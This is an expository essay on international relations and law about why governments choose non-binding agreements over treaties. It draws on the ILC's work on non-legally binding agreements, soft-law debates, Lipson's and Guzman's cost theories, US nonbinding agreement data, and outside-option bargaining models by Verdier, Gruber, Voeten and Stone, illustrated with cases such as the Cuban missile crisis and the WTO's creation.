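# Why states choose informal over formal international agreements: outside options, bargaining power and soft law

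## What makes an international agreement informal?

An international agreement is informal if it does not legally bind the states that make it. A treaty binds its parties under international law, so a state that breaks one commits a legal wrong and owes the other parties a remedy. A joint statement, declaration or memorandum of understanding usually creates no such duty, and a state that ignores one faces at most political consequences. Governments use informal agreements for important matters too. Examples include the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states accepted Europe's borders and a list of human-rights principles; the Plaza Accord of 1985, in which five governments agreed to lower the dollar's value; and the Basel Accord of 1988 on the capital that banks must hold.

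Political scientists have several explanations for why a government would prefer an informal agreement, which no court will uphold. Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that informal agreements are quick to make and easy to change. Other scholars argue that they leave powerful states more freedom or let governments avoid fights with legislatures. In 2015, Daniel Verdier argued that an informal agreement can hold when the parties are able to turn to other partners, because they may abandon a state that cheats. In his theory, a government that insists on a treaty reveals that it puts little value on its alternatives. Governments now face the same choice between formal and informal agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

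### The legal test

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether in one document or several, and "whatever its particular designation". An agreement's title therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty. The definition is also close to circular, because it gives no way to tell whether international law governs a given text. *Non-binding Agreements* (1969), a law-journal article, found no criteria for deciding this in the debates of the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the convention.

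Lawyers have since filled the gap by looking at what the parties intended. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society, resolved that the character of a doubtful text depends on the parties' intention, as shown by their words, the circumstances and their later behaviour. The Commission returned to the subject in 2023 and had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions by the summer of 2026. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, presented them in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. An agreement is not binding unless the parties share an intention to be bound. Where the text does not expressly indicate their intention, the available signs have to be weighed together in each case, and no single sign is enough. The Commission has yet to agree on a list of those signs.

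Drafters nonetheless follow settled conventions. The parties to a treaty "agree" or "undertake", and they "shall" do things, while participants in an informal text "intend" to do them, or "will", or "should". Treaties normally close with final clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal, which informal texts omit or replace with a bare date. Article 102 of the UN Charter also obliges member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a party cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN organ. Fife explained that the Commission likewise writes "participants" instead of "parties" and "adoption" instead of "conclusion", so that nobody confuses its subject with treaty law.

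The clearest sign that an agreement is informal is a clause stating that it has no legal force. The Commission's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, first proposed treating such a clause as sufficient proof of intention. Santalova (2026) reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the members settled on "normally sufficient" because another provision, such as one on dispute settlement, might contradict the clause. They disagreed over whether the clause even creates a presumption.

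Courts have had to classify agreements that have marks of both formality and informality. Kenya and Somalia signed a memorandum of understanding in 2009 about their claims to the seabed. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that it was a treaty, pointing to its clause on entry into force and to Kenya's request to register it, which Somalia did not protest against for almost five years. Rwanda and the United Kingdom used a memorandum in April 2022, then a treaty, then diplomatic notes for a single policy, the transfer of asylum seekers to Rwanda. All of these appear in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) in their later dispute. After Britain dropped the scheme, Rwanda claimed at least £60 million. Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal* reported that a majority of the tribunal found that Rwanda had given up the payments for April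 2025 and April 2026 in notes of November 2024, which few outsiders would recognise as an agreement.

Some documents combine binding and nonbinding parts. The United States and Ukraine signed a binding security agreement in June 2024 with an annex that, as the International Law Commission (2025) noted, disclaims any rights or obligations. Santalova gives two examples of the reverse. The Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment, both regional codes of conduct on maritime crime, disclaim legal force except for one provision each. Forteau had written that any binding provision automatically turns the whole text into a treaty, but after Commission members raised these codes, he promised to address such exceptions in his commentary. In other cases, the parties may want to leave a document's legal status unclear. In *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977), Oscar Schachter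 describes how readers drew opposite conclusions about the wartime agreements of Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam, and suspects "a calculated ambiguity".

A non-binding text can still have legal consequences. The Institut de Droit International accepted that a mere declaration of intent can come to bind its author through estoppel, the rule that stops a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on. Members of the Commission added that an informal agreement can serve as evidence of how the parties to an existing treaty understand it. Both effects are incidental, and the agreement itself still creates no duty.

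### Obligation, precision and delegation

In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Robert Keohane, with colleagues, proposed measuring the "legalization" of an arrangement on three scales instead of with a yes-or-no test. Obligation is how strongly a rule binds. Precision is how exactly the rule states what a party must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much power the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule. The scales can vary independently, as three texts show.

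| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Partnership Agreement, Rwanda and United Kingdom | High: a treaty | Fairly high on money: the states fixed the finances in diplomatic notes | High: either side can go to arbitration |
| Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines | None in law | High: a detailed list of items under export control | None: no secretariat or court |
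| UN Forest Principles, 1992 | None in law: the title begins "Non-Legally Binding" | Low: general aims for managing forests | None |

Rwanda brought its claim under Article 22 of the asylum treaty, which provides for arbitration (Transnational Dispute Management, 2026). The missile regime's 35 members follow a common export policy for precisely specified equipment, software and technology, but they describe the regime as an informal political understanding. An agreement can therefore set out exactly what governments are expected to do without legally binding them.

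Also in 2000, Abbott and Duncan Snidal used these scales to define "soft law". They call an arrangement hard law if it is binding, precise and backed by delegation, and soft law if it is weaker on any of the scales, so hardness is a matter of degree. The missile regime is soft because it is not binding, but a binding treaty is also soft if it is full of vague aspirations.

Kal Raustiala, a law professor, rejects this usage. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), he divides agreements into "contracts", which are legally binding, and "pledges", which are not, with no category in between. He grants that other properties come in degrees, including substance (how far an agreement requires states to change what they do) and structure (the machinery for monitoring and punishing breaches). He objects that "soft law" confuses these properties with legal status. A duty can be loosely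 worded and still be law. An American statute tells the president to use such means as he thinks "necessary and proper" to free a citizen held hostage abroad, and nobody calls the statute soft law. Many constitutional rules are also law, though judges are unlikely to enforce them. Raustiala adds that negotiators rarely if ever label an accord "soft law"; analysts apply the label afterwards. He also declines to use precision as a measure, since an exact rule is not always better than a loose one and much depends on who will later interpret it.

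The line between binding and non-binding agreements can be hard to find, as with the Kenyan memorandum. Raustiala concedes that such cases exist, but regards them as highly unusual. Doubt about whether a text is binding also does not make it half-binding. The court in the Kenyan case still had to choose between binding and non-binding, and the Commission's draft conclusions of 2026 likewise treat an agreement as either legally binding or not. Abbott and Snidal are right that a vague treaty without a court may restrain a government less than a precise pledge does, but that is a reason to record legal status, precision and enforcement separately. The separation matters particularly for Verdier's theory, which concerns the choice of legal form. If vague treaties and precise pledges were both classed as "soft", no one could tell whether states had chosen the form that the theory predicts.

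From here on, a formal agreement, or treaty, is one that binds its parties under international law, whatever its title. An informal agreement is an understanding between states, written or oral, that creates no duty under international law. The Commission limits its project to written texts, though its members accept that oral agreements can be formal or informal. The term "soft law" appears only where a cited author uses it.

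### Agreements, organizations and tacit cooperation

An informal agreement is also different from an informal organization. The Plaza Accord was a single text, whereas the G20 is a continuing forum in which the leaders of large economies meet under a rotating chair. Another informal organization, the Proliferation Security Initiative, brings states together to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Neither body has a founding treaty or a headquarters. Members of such a body can issue a series of informal agreements, and they can also sign a treaty among themselves. Formal organizations can have informal practices too. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, cite the practice of always appointing an American to head the World Bank.

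The standard count of informal organizations comes from Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*. To enter their data a body must meet three conditions:

- It is an association of at least three states, whose ministers, ambassadors, heads of government or officials of similar authority regularly attend.
- Its members share explicit expectations, in a communiqué or declaration for instance, but no treaty in the UN Treaty Series established it.
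- It holds recurrent meetings and has no permanent secretariat, headquarters or staff of its own.

The rule leaves out two-state arrangements, networks of technical officials and blocs that operate within a formal organization. It yields 149 bodies since 1815, when the great powers began the Concert of Europe. By 2017, 19 of the 149 had ended without a replacement. Vabulas and Snidal count a body as ended after ten years without activity. Another 36 had become more formal: 4 adopted a treaty, 21 added a secretariat and 11 did both. The remaining 94 still met every condition and were on average 19 years old. The 13 percent that ended is a lower share than the 34 percent of formal organizations that have ended since 1815, although most of the informal bodies are younger and have had less time to end.

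The number of informal international organizations depends heavily on the definition used. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* counts as informal every international organization that states founded with a non-binding instrument, whether or not it has a secretariat. By that definition, a third of the international organizations now operating are informal. The direction of change depends less on the definition. Westerwinter and colleagues, who identify informal organizations by Vabulas and Snidal's method, found 28 in 1990 and 82 in 2014, while the number of formal organizations grew by only about 7 percent. In Vabulas and Snidal's data, security is the main focus of 32 percent of informal organizations and 4 percent of formal ones, which suggests that states do not reserve informality for minor issues.

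Treaties are publicly recorded, and in 2005 Raustiala put the number in the UN's database at over fifty thousand. No comparable total exists for informal agreements, because states have no duty to register them and often prefer to keep them secret.

Tacit cooperation is neither a formal nor an informal agreement, because even an informal agreement requires something that the states have accepted together. Two states may each hold back from a disputed border because the other does, without either promising to. Parallel announcements come closer to an agreement, but the International Law Commission still excludes them from its topic when each state acts separately. Its example is the pair of maritime proclamations by Chile and Peru, which Chile later described as "concordant unilateral proclamations".

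### Cheating, leaving and signalling

States need a reason to keep an agreement, whether it is formal or informal. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest model of why keeping one is difficult. Suppose states A and B agree to stop building a certain missile, and each can either comply or build in secret. The table gives both states' payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
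|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating in both cases, and so does B, so both cheat and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Putting the agreement into a treaty does not change these payoffs by itself, because no world police force collects fines. It changes them if breaking the law brings a state an extra loss, through damage to its reputation or retaliation. Any extra loss above 2 makes complying the better choice whatever the other side does. With a loss of 3, for example, cheating on a partner that complies brings 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from complying. Under an informal agreement, that loss has to come from something other than breaking the law.

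Verdier looks for it in the outside option, which is what a state can get if it leaves the agreement, by acting alone or with another partner. Outside options also shape the terms of a deal. Suppose that A and B can build a satellite system together that is worth 100, and that each could get 20 on its own. Cooperation then creates a surplus of 100 − 20 − 20 = 60. If they divide the surplus equally, each receives its 20 plus half of 60, which makes 50. Now a third state offers A a project worth 60 to A. The surplus from working with B falls to 100 − 60 − 20 = 20, and an equal division gives A 60 + 10 = 70 and B 20 + 10 = 30. In general, if V is the total value and a and b are the two outside options, A receives

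(V + a − b) / 2.

A's share rises with the difference between its own outside option and B's. Bargaining power here means a state's ability to obtain terms it prefers, which grows as its alternatives improve relative to the other side's. A gets more because leaving has become a better option for it, even though it contributes nothing new to the satellite system. Game theorists also use a stricter model, in which a threat to leave affects the split only if leaving would give the state more than it would receive anyway. In that model A gets 60 and B gets 40, a smaller shift in the same direction. Once A's alternative is worth more than 80, no division of the 100 can satisfy both states, so there is no deal.

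Both calculations assume that each state knows the other's payoffs. In practice, a government has to guess whether its partner means to comply and how good the partner's alternatives are, and the partner has reason to bluff. A government can reveal its intentions through a costly signal, an act that a state with other intentions would lose too much by imitating. Suppose that winning B's trust is worth 10 to any state, and that opening its bases to inspectors takes 4 from an honest state's payoff and 15 from that of a state with hidden missiles. The honest state gains 6 overall by opening its bases and the other would lose 5, so B can infer honesty from a state's willingness to be inspected. B learns nothing from a speech about peaceful intentions, because either state could give one without losing anything. Similarly, the choice of a treaty over an informal agreement gives B information only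 if the burden of ratifying, or the gain from being believed, differs between the kinds of state that B is trying to tell apart.

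## What do states gain and lose when they avoid a treaty?

In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson gave four reasons why a government might choose an informal agreement over a treaty. It may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, or keep the option to revise or renounce the agreement later. It may also need a deal quickly.

Lipson starts from the claim that no international agreement binds states as a contract binds businesses. A judge can make a business pay damages for breaking a contract, but states have to enforce their own bargains, with or without a treaty. In his view, governments use treaties to stake their reputation on a promise by making it in the most solemn and public form available. A government that breaks a treaty then finds it harder to make other deals. How much this hurts depends on whether other states notice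 the breach, whether the government had a good reputation to lose, and how much it values future deals. Governments facing war or economic crisis care much less about the future, so alliance treaties are least reliable when states face war, the very situation they sign them for.

A government that makes an informal promise can withdraw with less damage to its reputation, but its partners have less reason to rely on it. Lipson expects governments to accept this trade-off when speed, privacy or flexibility matters more to them than reliability. OPEC's members, a group of oil exporters, set their production quotas informally so that they can change them as the market moves. Lipson expects governments to use treaties where conditions change slowly, as with weapons that take years to build.

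Lipson uses "informal" broadly to include executive agreements, which a head of government can conclude without full ratification, although many of these are treaties under international law. A wish to avoid the Senate can explain why an American president prefers an executive agreement to a ratified treaty, but not why a president would avoid making any legal commitment at all.

### The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis

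Lipson's most dramatic case is the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made several inconsistent proposals for a settlement. On 27 October President Kennedy accepted the basic terms of the most conciliatory one, a letter dated the day before, and set a short deadline for a reply. Under these terms, the Soviet Union would remove its missiles and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. The two leaders never signed a joint text, and their letters were the whole written agreement.

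Kennedy kept another part of the deal out of the letters. He sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to speak to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey* concluded from declassified records that Kennedy privately gave "a hedged promise" to withdraw the missiles at some point. When Khrushchev tried to record the trade in a letter soon afterwards, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back.

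Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the main terms by letter because they had little time. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed the following year, took eight years to complete. The promise about Turkey stayed oral because Turkey belonged to NATO, and Kennedy did not want to appear to trade away an ally's missiles under threat. This secrecy hurt Khrushchev, who looked humiliated because he could not show anyone the concession.

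The case supports Lipson on speed and visibility, but it offers little evidence about flexibility, since each side wanted the other's promise to last. It also cannot show how governments choose when they have time, because nuclear war was possible within days and nobody could have waited for the Senate to approve a treaty.

Secrecy can also mislead a government's own legislature. In the early Cold War, West European governments helped the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but insisted on secrecy because the embargo was unpopular with their own publics. The US Congress never learned of their help, and in 1951 it passed a law to cut off aid to European allies that did not join the embargo.

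### Why would a state weaken its own promise?

Abbott and Snidal (2000) identify two drawbacks of hard law, which they call contracting costs and sovereignty costs. Contracting costs are the time and effort of reaching an agreement. These are higher for hard law because negotiators draft binding, precise rules more carefully, consult more lawyers and then wait for ratification. Sovereignty costs are what a government loses when outsiders gain a say over its decisions. They can range from one unwelcome outcome to a foreign court's authority over how a state treats its own citizens. Abbott and Snidal also argue that hard law saves effort later, because exact rules and a court leave less to argue about. They expect governments to accept hard law when a partner's cheating would do great harm and be difficult to detect.

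Sovereignty costs are a better explanation for why governments avoid courts than for why they avoid treaties. Governments that fear foreign judges can sign a treaty without a dispute clause, and many do, which binds them legally but leaves them in control of how to interpret their obligations. Contracting costs bear more directly on the choice of legal form, because a treaty, unlike a memorandum, usually requires ratification.

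States often make informal agreements, and most of their treaties contain no mandatory procedure for settling disputes. The legal scholar Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, found this puzzling. Companies want enforceable contracts because each can then rely on the other and both profit. States find it much harder to make believable promises, so they should use every means of strengthening them. Guzman names three: making the agreement a treaty, requiring the parties to submit disputes to an outside body, and monitoring compliance.

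One explanation for why states avoid treaties depends on who receives the penalty for a violation. When a company breaks a contract, it pays damages to the other company, so together they lose only legal fees. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, and the injured state gains little or nothing from that loss. A stronger agreement prevents some violations but increases the two states' combined loss from those that still occur.

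An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour an informal agreement. Suppose state B gains 10 if state A complies and nothing if A cheats. How much A loses by complying depends on circumstances that neither state can foresee. A loses 3 in reputation if it breaks an informal agreement and 6 if it breaks a treaty. The last two columns give A's choice and the states' combined payoff.

| A's circumstances | A's cost of complying | Informal agreement | Treaty |
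|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | Complies: 10 − 1 = 9 | Complies: 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Strain | 4 | Cheats: −3 | Complies: 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Crisis | 20 | Cheats: −3 | Cheats: −6 |

Compared with an informal agreement, the treaty makes the pair better off by 9 under strain and worse off by 3 in a crisis. If the chance of strain is 20 percent and the chance of crisis is 10 percent, the treaty adds 0.2 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 on average. If the chances are 5 and 25 percent, the average is 0.05 × 9 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.3, so the informal agreement is better. Under a system of damages, A would pay its 6 to B in a crisis, so the pair would lose nothing and the treaty would always be at least as good as the informal agreement.

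Guzman offers this as an addition to other explanations. Paying damages would remove the problem, but he takes it as given that states almost never agree to pay them to each other and does not explain why. His theory implies that states should avoid treaties when they expect violations that no realistic penalty could prevent. It works less well for agreements that both sides expect to keep, because a penalty that is never imposed causes no loss.

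### Going around the legislature

Domestic law gives governments another reason to prefer informal agreements, and the best data come from the United States. A president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty under the Constitution. Presidents can instead conclude a binding executive agreement, with authority from Congress, an earlier treaty or their own constitutional powers. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023) reports that most commentators limit agreements on the president's own authority to matters such as recognizing foreign governments and settling claims. Presidents make non-binding agreements on practically any subject, without a vote. An informal agreement is therefore the only option left when Congress will not approve a deal and the president's own powers do not cover it, which answers the question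 left open by Lipson's broad definition. Secretary of State John Kerry said the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was kept out of the Senate because "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

Governments sometimes make a single provision of a treaty non-binding so that they can join without legislative approval. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but its negotiators wrote that developed countries "should", not "shall", take on economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. This wording allowed the Obama administration to join without asking Congress. The administration carried out its pledge through regulations under older statutes.

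No office collected American non-binding agreements, so nobody had counted them before Bradley and colleagues built two databases. The first holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The second holds more than 2,400 other agreements from 34 agencies, most of which look like treaties, with numbered articles and withdrawal clauses. To build it, the researchers examined 82 agencies and offices, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might qualify, but had handed over only several hundred by May 2023.

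The number of non-binding agreements in the databases rose between 1989 and 2016 and was beginning to overtake the number of binding ones. Old records are harder to find, so part of this rise may be an artefact. But almost all the officials whom they interviewed also reported an increase, as did all but one of their foreign respondents. Binding agreements declined over the same years:

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate per year | Executive agreements per year |
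|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | about 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | about 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | about 5 | 148 |

Opposition in the Senate cannot explain all of this, because executive agreements also became rarer, and many of them need no vote after the negotiations. Officials also said that non-binding agreements save paperwork. An agency needs the State Department's approval before it negotiates a binding agreement and again before it concludes one. For a non-binding agreement, an official at the Federal Trade Commission described a short exchange of emails, in which the State Department might ask the agency to change "shall" to "intend to". The domestic law of one partner can also decide the form of an agreement for both. A nuclear regulator said that her counterparts in Canada, Australia and India cannot sign binding agreements at agency level.

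Governments may want to avoid scrutiny even where the legislature has no veto. British law requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for at least 21 days before ratifying it, but this requirement does not cover memoranda. The first asylum arrangement with Rwanda was a memorandum of April 2022, so the requirement did not apply, and a committee of the House of Lords opened an inquiry. The political scientist Charles Roger also gives domestic politics a central place in his account of informal organizations.

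For half a century, American law made it easier to hide an informal agreement than a binding one. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 obliged the executive to report binding agreements to Congress, and the State Department read it as excluding all others. Congress changed this in December 2022. Since September 2023 the executive has had to report and publish a non-binding agreement in two cases:

- It "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy.
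- The chair or the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing.

Bradley and colleagues warn that the executive has great discretion to judge what is significant. The law also exempts agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department had concluded 540 of the agreements in their database, more than any other agency, so the exemption excludes a large share of these agreements.

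### Do states keep treaties better than informal promises?

Officials who choose a binding agreement usually do so because they want the other side to take it seriously. The US aviation regulator insists on one whenever money or staff change hands, partly so it can make the other state repay its expenses. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, adds that negotiators may want domestic courts to enforce the terms. Ratification can also show a partner how much support an agreement has at home. A president who bypasses the legislature gives up that evidence, and the partner has to guess whether the next president will keep the promise.

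It is much harder to show that states keep binding promises better than non-binding ones. Many international lawyers have observed that states comply with most of their treaties. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected that states may comply because they sign only easy treaties. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. A state that plans to build 100 missiles and signs a limit of 110 will comply perfectly without changing its plans. They argued that deeper agreements create stronger temptations to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. A high rate of compliance is therefore not evidence that enforcement is unnecessary.

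Researchers have tested this objection on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, which commits governments that accept it not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments already differed from the others, and that accounting for this removed much of the effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and still found a difference. The legal commitment probably has some effect, though a smaller one than a simple comparison suggests. None of these studies compared a treaty with an informal agreement on the same subject.

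That comparison has the same selection problem, because governments choose the form partly by how difficult they expect compliance to be. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her agency prefers non-binding agreements because it might lose the funding to carry them out. If other agencies reason like this, informal agreements will have a worse compliance record even if legal status makes no difference. But governments may also save treaties for partners they distrust, which would make treaties look worse. Nobody can tell from the two compliance rates alone what the legal form contributed.

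Compliance is also a poor measure of what an agreement achieves. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea declared, without a treaty, that they would halve the nutrients they put into the sea by 1995. Most met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen. Even so, they may have changed their behaviour more than states that comply fully with an undemanding treaty. The declaration does not account for all of this change, since the European Community passed binding laws on sewage and nitrates in 1991. The example fits Raustiala's point that an agreement's legal form is separate from the depth of its commitments.

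Even treaties often lack formal means of enforcement. Koremenos (2014) noted that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's ideas about informality or the related ones of Downs and Rocke. In *What's left out and why?*, she proposes a way to find treaties whose parties may have left punishment to informal means. She first uses a large set of agreements to predict which ones should provide for punishment, given the kind of problem the parties face. She then picks out those that are predicted to have such a provision but don't. This separates them from treaties that need no enforcement, such as an agreement on a common technical standard, whereas a simple count of clauses would group the two together.

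A missing clause is only indirect evidence. The parties may have expected to punish cheating informally, for example by cutting aid or ending other cooperation. They may have failed to agree on a penalty, or never have meant to enforce the treaty. The model might also be wrong about the problem. To choose between these possibilities, a researcher has to look at what the parties did when someone broke the rules.

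### What the cost explanation leaves open

Having less to lose from an informal agreement may lead a government to make one, but it doesn't give the government a reason to comply. Lipson's argument suggests that cheating should be more common under informal agreements, because it does less damage to the cheater's reputation. In the example with invented numbers, state A kept the informal agreement in calm times only because cheating would still have carried a penalty of 3.

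What states gain and lose by avoiding a treaty depends partly on what they agree to do. Of the treaty-like texts that Bradley and colleagues collected, 57 percent provide for cooperation between regulators and 53 percent for exchanging information, and many do both. Neither side has to invest much before it sees whether the other is doing its part, and if one regulator stops sending information, the other can stop too. A state can hardly protect itself this way when it has to act first or might discover cheating too late.

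Governments nonetheless make informal agreements where they have much more at stake. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 in return for American promises not to invade the island and to withdraw the Jupiter missiles. No treaty contained either promise, and Kennedy refused to put the second in writing. The United States withdrew the Jupiters in 1963 and did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War. Lipson's reasons explain why the two leaders settled the crisis by letter and by word of mouth, but not what each side expected to lose by breaking its word.

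## How do outside options give a state power over the form of an agreement?

Governments often disagree about the form of an agreement. One may want a treaty with a court while another wants only a statement of intentions, and the outcome depends partly on which of them can better do without the other. Power-based theories start from this difference in outside options, whereas Lipson and Guzman explain form by what suits the states that make the agreement, as if they chose it together. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, borrowed the idea of an outside option from power-based theories, but he uses it mainly to explain why states keep informal agreements.

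### Going it alone

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argues that some states join an institution because others can go ahead without them, an ability he calls "go-it-alone power". He disputes many scholars' assumption that states join only if doing so leaves them better off. Suppose states A and B can form a trade bloc with or without C.

| | A and B get (each) | C gets |
|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 10 | 10 |
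| A and B form a bloc alone | 13 | 4 |
| All three form a bloc | 14 | 7 |

C prefers the status quo but cannot preserve it, because A and B gain from forming a bloc even if C stays out. C must therefore choose between joining, which gives it 7, and staying out, which gives it 4. It joins voluntarily but ends up 3 worse off than before. A and B gain bargaining power here by making C's alternative worse, whereas the state in the earlier satellite example gained it by finding a better alternative for itself.

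Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada had signed their own trade agreement in 1988, so a North America without a trade agreement was no longer an option for Mexico. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's account of why states join international institutions but rejected his explanation of why those institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

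The creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a clear example of going it alone. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, obliged each member to give all the others the lowest tariffs it gave to anyone. Most developing countries could therefore export on good terms while opening their own markets very little. Steinberg (2009) recounts in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* that American and European negotiators agreed in 1991 on a plan they called "the power play". Their governments would leave the GATT and sign a new version with the same substance, but they would owe low tariffs only to countries that accepted the whole package of WTO agreements, including several that most developing countries had refused. A country that held out would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. The WTO opened in 1995 on these terms.

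The GATT and the WTO have made decisions by consensus, so in principle any member can block one. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), Steinberg distinguishes two ways of reaching consensus. In law-based bargaining, members respect each other's formal equality and gain about equally. In power-based bargaining, strong members use leverage from outside the rules, and some of the others may end up worse off. He found that members opened trade rounds with law-based bargaining and closed them with power-based bargaining, so their equal right to block decisions mattered least at the close, which is the only point when a round produces binding law.

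In this case, the strongest states used their outside option to get a more formal arrangement, with more binding rules and a stronger system for settling disputes. Outside options can explain whose preference prevailed in 1995, but not why the United States and Europe preferred a more formal arrangement.

The United States and the European Union later weakened their own threat by signing preferential trade agreements, which guarantee their partners' market access separately from the WTO. By 2009 the European Union had such agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had them with 15. Steinberg argues that the two powers therefore cannot repeat the power play, because many of the countries they would need to pressure no longer depend on the WTO for access.

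### Getting past a veto

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), the political scientist Erik Voeten uses the United States' ability to act outside the Council to explain why the members cooperated so much more after the Cold War ended.

As an invented example, suppose that the Council can choose any level of intervention in a country from 0 (no action) to 10. A superpower wants 10 and a rival with a veto wants 0. Each loses one point for every step between the outcome and what it wants. If the Council refuses, the superpower can intervene at level 10 with its allies, but it loses 4 points in money and foreign support by acting without approval.

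| Outcome | Superpower's loss | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 |
| Council approves action at level 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Superpower acts outside the Council at level 10 | 4 | 10 |

After a veto, the superpower would act anyway, because it would lose 4 by acting and 10 by doing nothing. The rival can foresee this, so it expects to lose 10 if it vetoes and does better to let a resolution at level 7 pass. The superpower also prefers that resolution, since approval spares it the loss from going alone. Both sides would accept any level between 6 and 10.

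Without the outside option, the rival would veto all of these resolutions, because it loses nothing if nobody acts. It would also veto them if acting alone cost the superpower 12, because the superpower would then prefer to do nothing. The superpower's influence therefore depends on what the rival believes acting alone would cost the superpower. Allies can reduce that cost by joining in.

Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied Voeten's argument to Syria's chemical weapons. The United States had threatened air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. Russia, which had vetoed earlier resolutions on Syria, then negotiated a disarmament plan with the United States, and the Council unanimously endorsed it two weeks later. The sequence fits the argument, but the threat may not have been decisive. President Obama was struggling to find votes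 in Congress for the strikes, and Russia had its own reasons to want the weapons secured.

The example also implies that a superpower should never have to carry out its threat, since some resolution is always better for both sides. Yet NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval. The other members may have doubted that the United States would act alone, or they may have wanted to deny it approval whether or not it did. Approval is valuable partly because it informs other governments about the intentions of the state using force, as Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs*.

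### What weak states get in return

If a powerful state can override the rules whenever it likes, weaker states have little reason to join an organization with it. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011), a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the WTO and the European Union, argues that members solve this problem through a usually tacit exchange. The strong state lets the others have a larger share of formal control than their power would bring them, and in ordinary times the organization follows its written rules. In return, the others let the strong state take control informally when its core interests are at stake. In Stone's view, a state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would badly hurt it, because everyone knows that it could leave, while weaker states can make that promise because they would lose more by leaving.

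The exchange works only if the strong state restrains itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that weaker members gain 3 in a year when the organization follows its rules and lose 6 in a year when the strong state takes over. Outside the organization, they would get 0. If the strong state takes over in one year out of ten, they get 9 × 3 − 6 = 21 over the decade. If it takes over in four, they get 6 × 3 − 4 × 6 = −6 and would do better to leave. With these payoffs, they stay as long as it takes over less than a third of the time.

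Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, also uses this reasoning to predict how formal an organization will be. He expects more informality where power is more unequal and where the leading state's interests change more suddenly. Where several states are strong enough to manipulate an organization, they need transparent rules before they will give it much authority. He points to the European Union, which is more formal in trade than in security policy.

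The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) explains how the United States could control IMF decisions with only about 17 percent of the votes. The IMF's executive board almost always decides unanimously and cannot amend a loan programme that the staff has already negotiated, so a state has to exert influence earlier, while the staff is preparing the terms. Most directors on the board see little of this stage and do not receive the negotiators' confidential briefs. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Korea.

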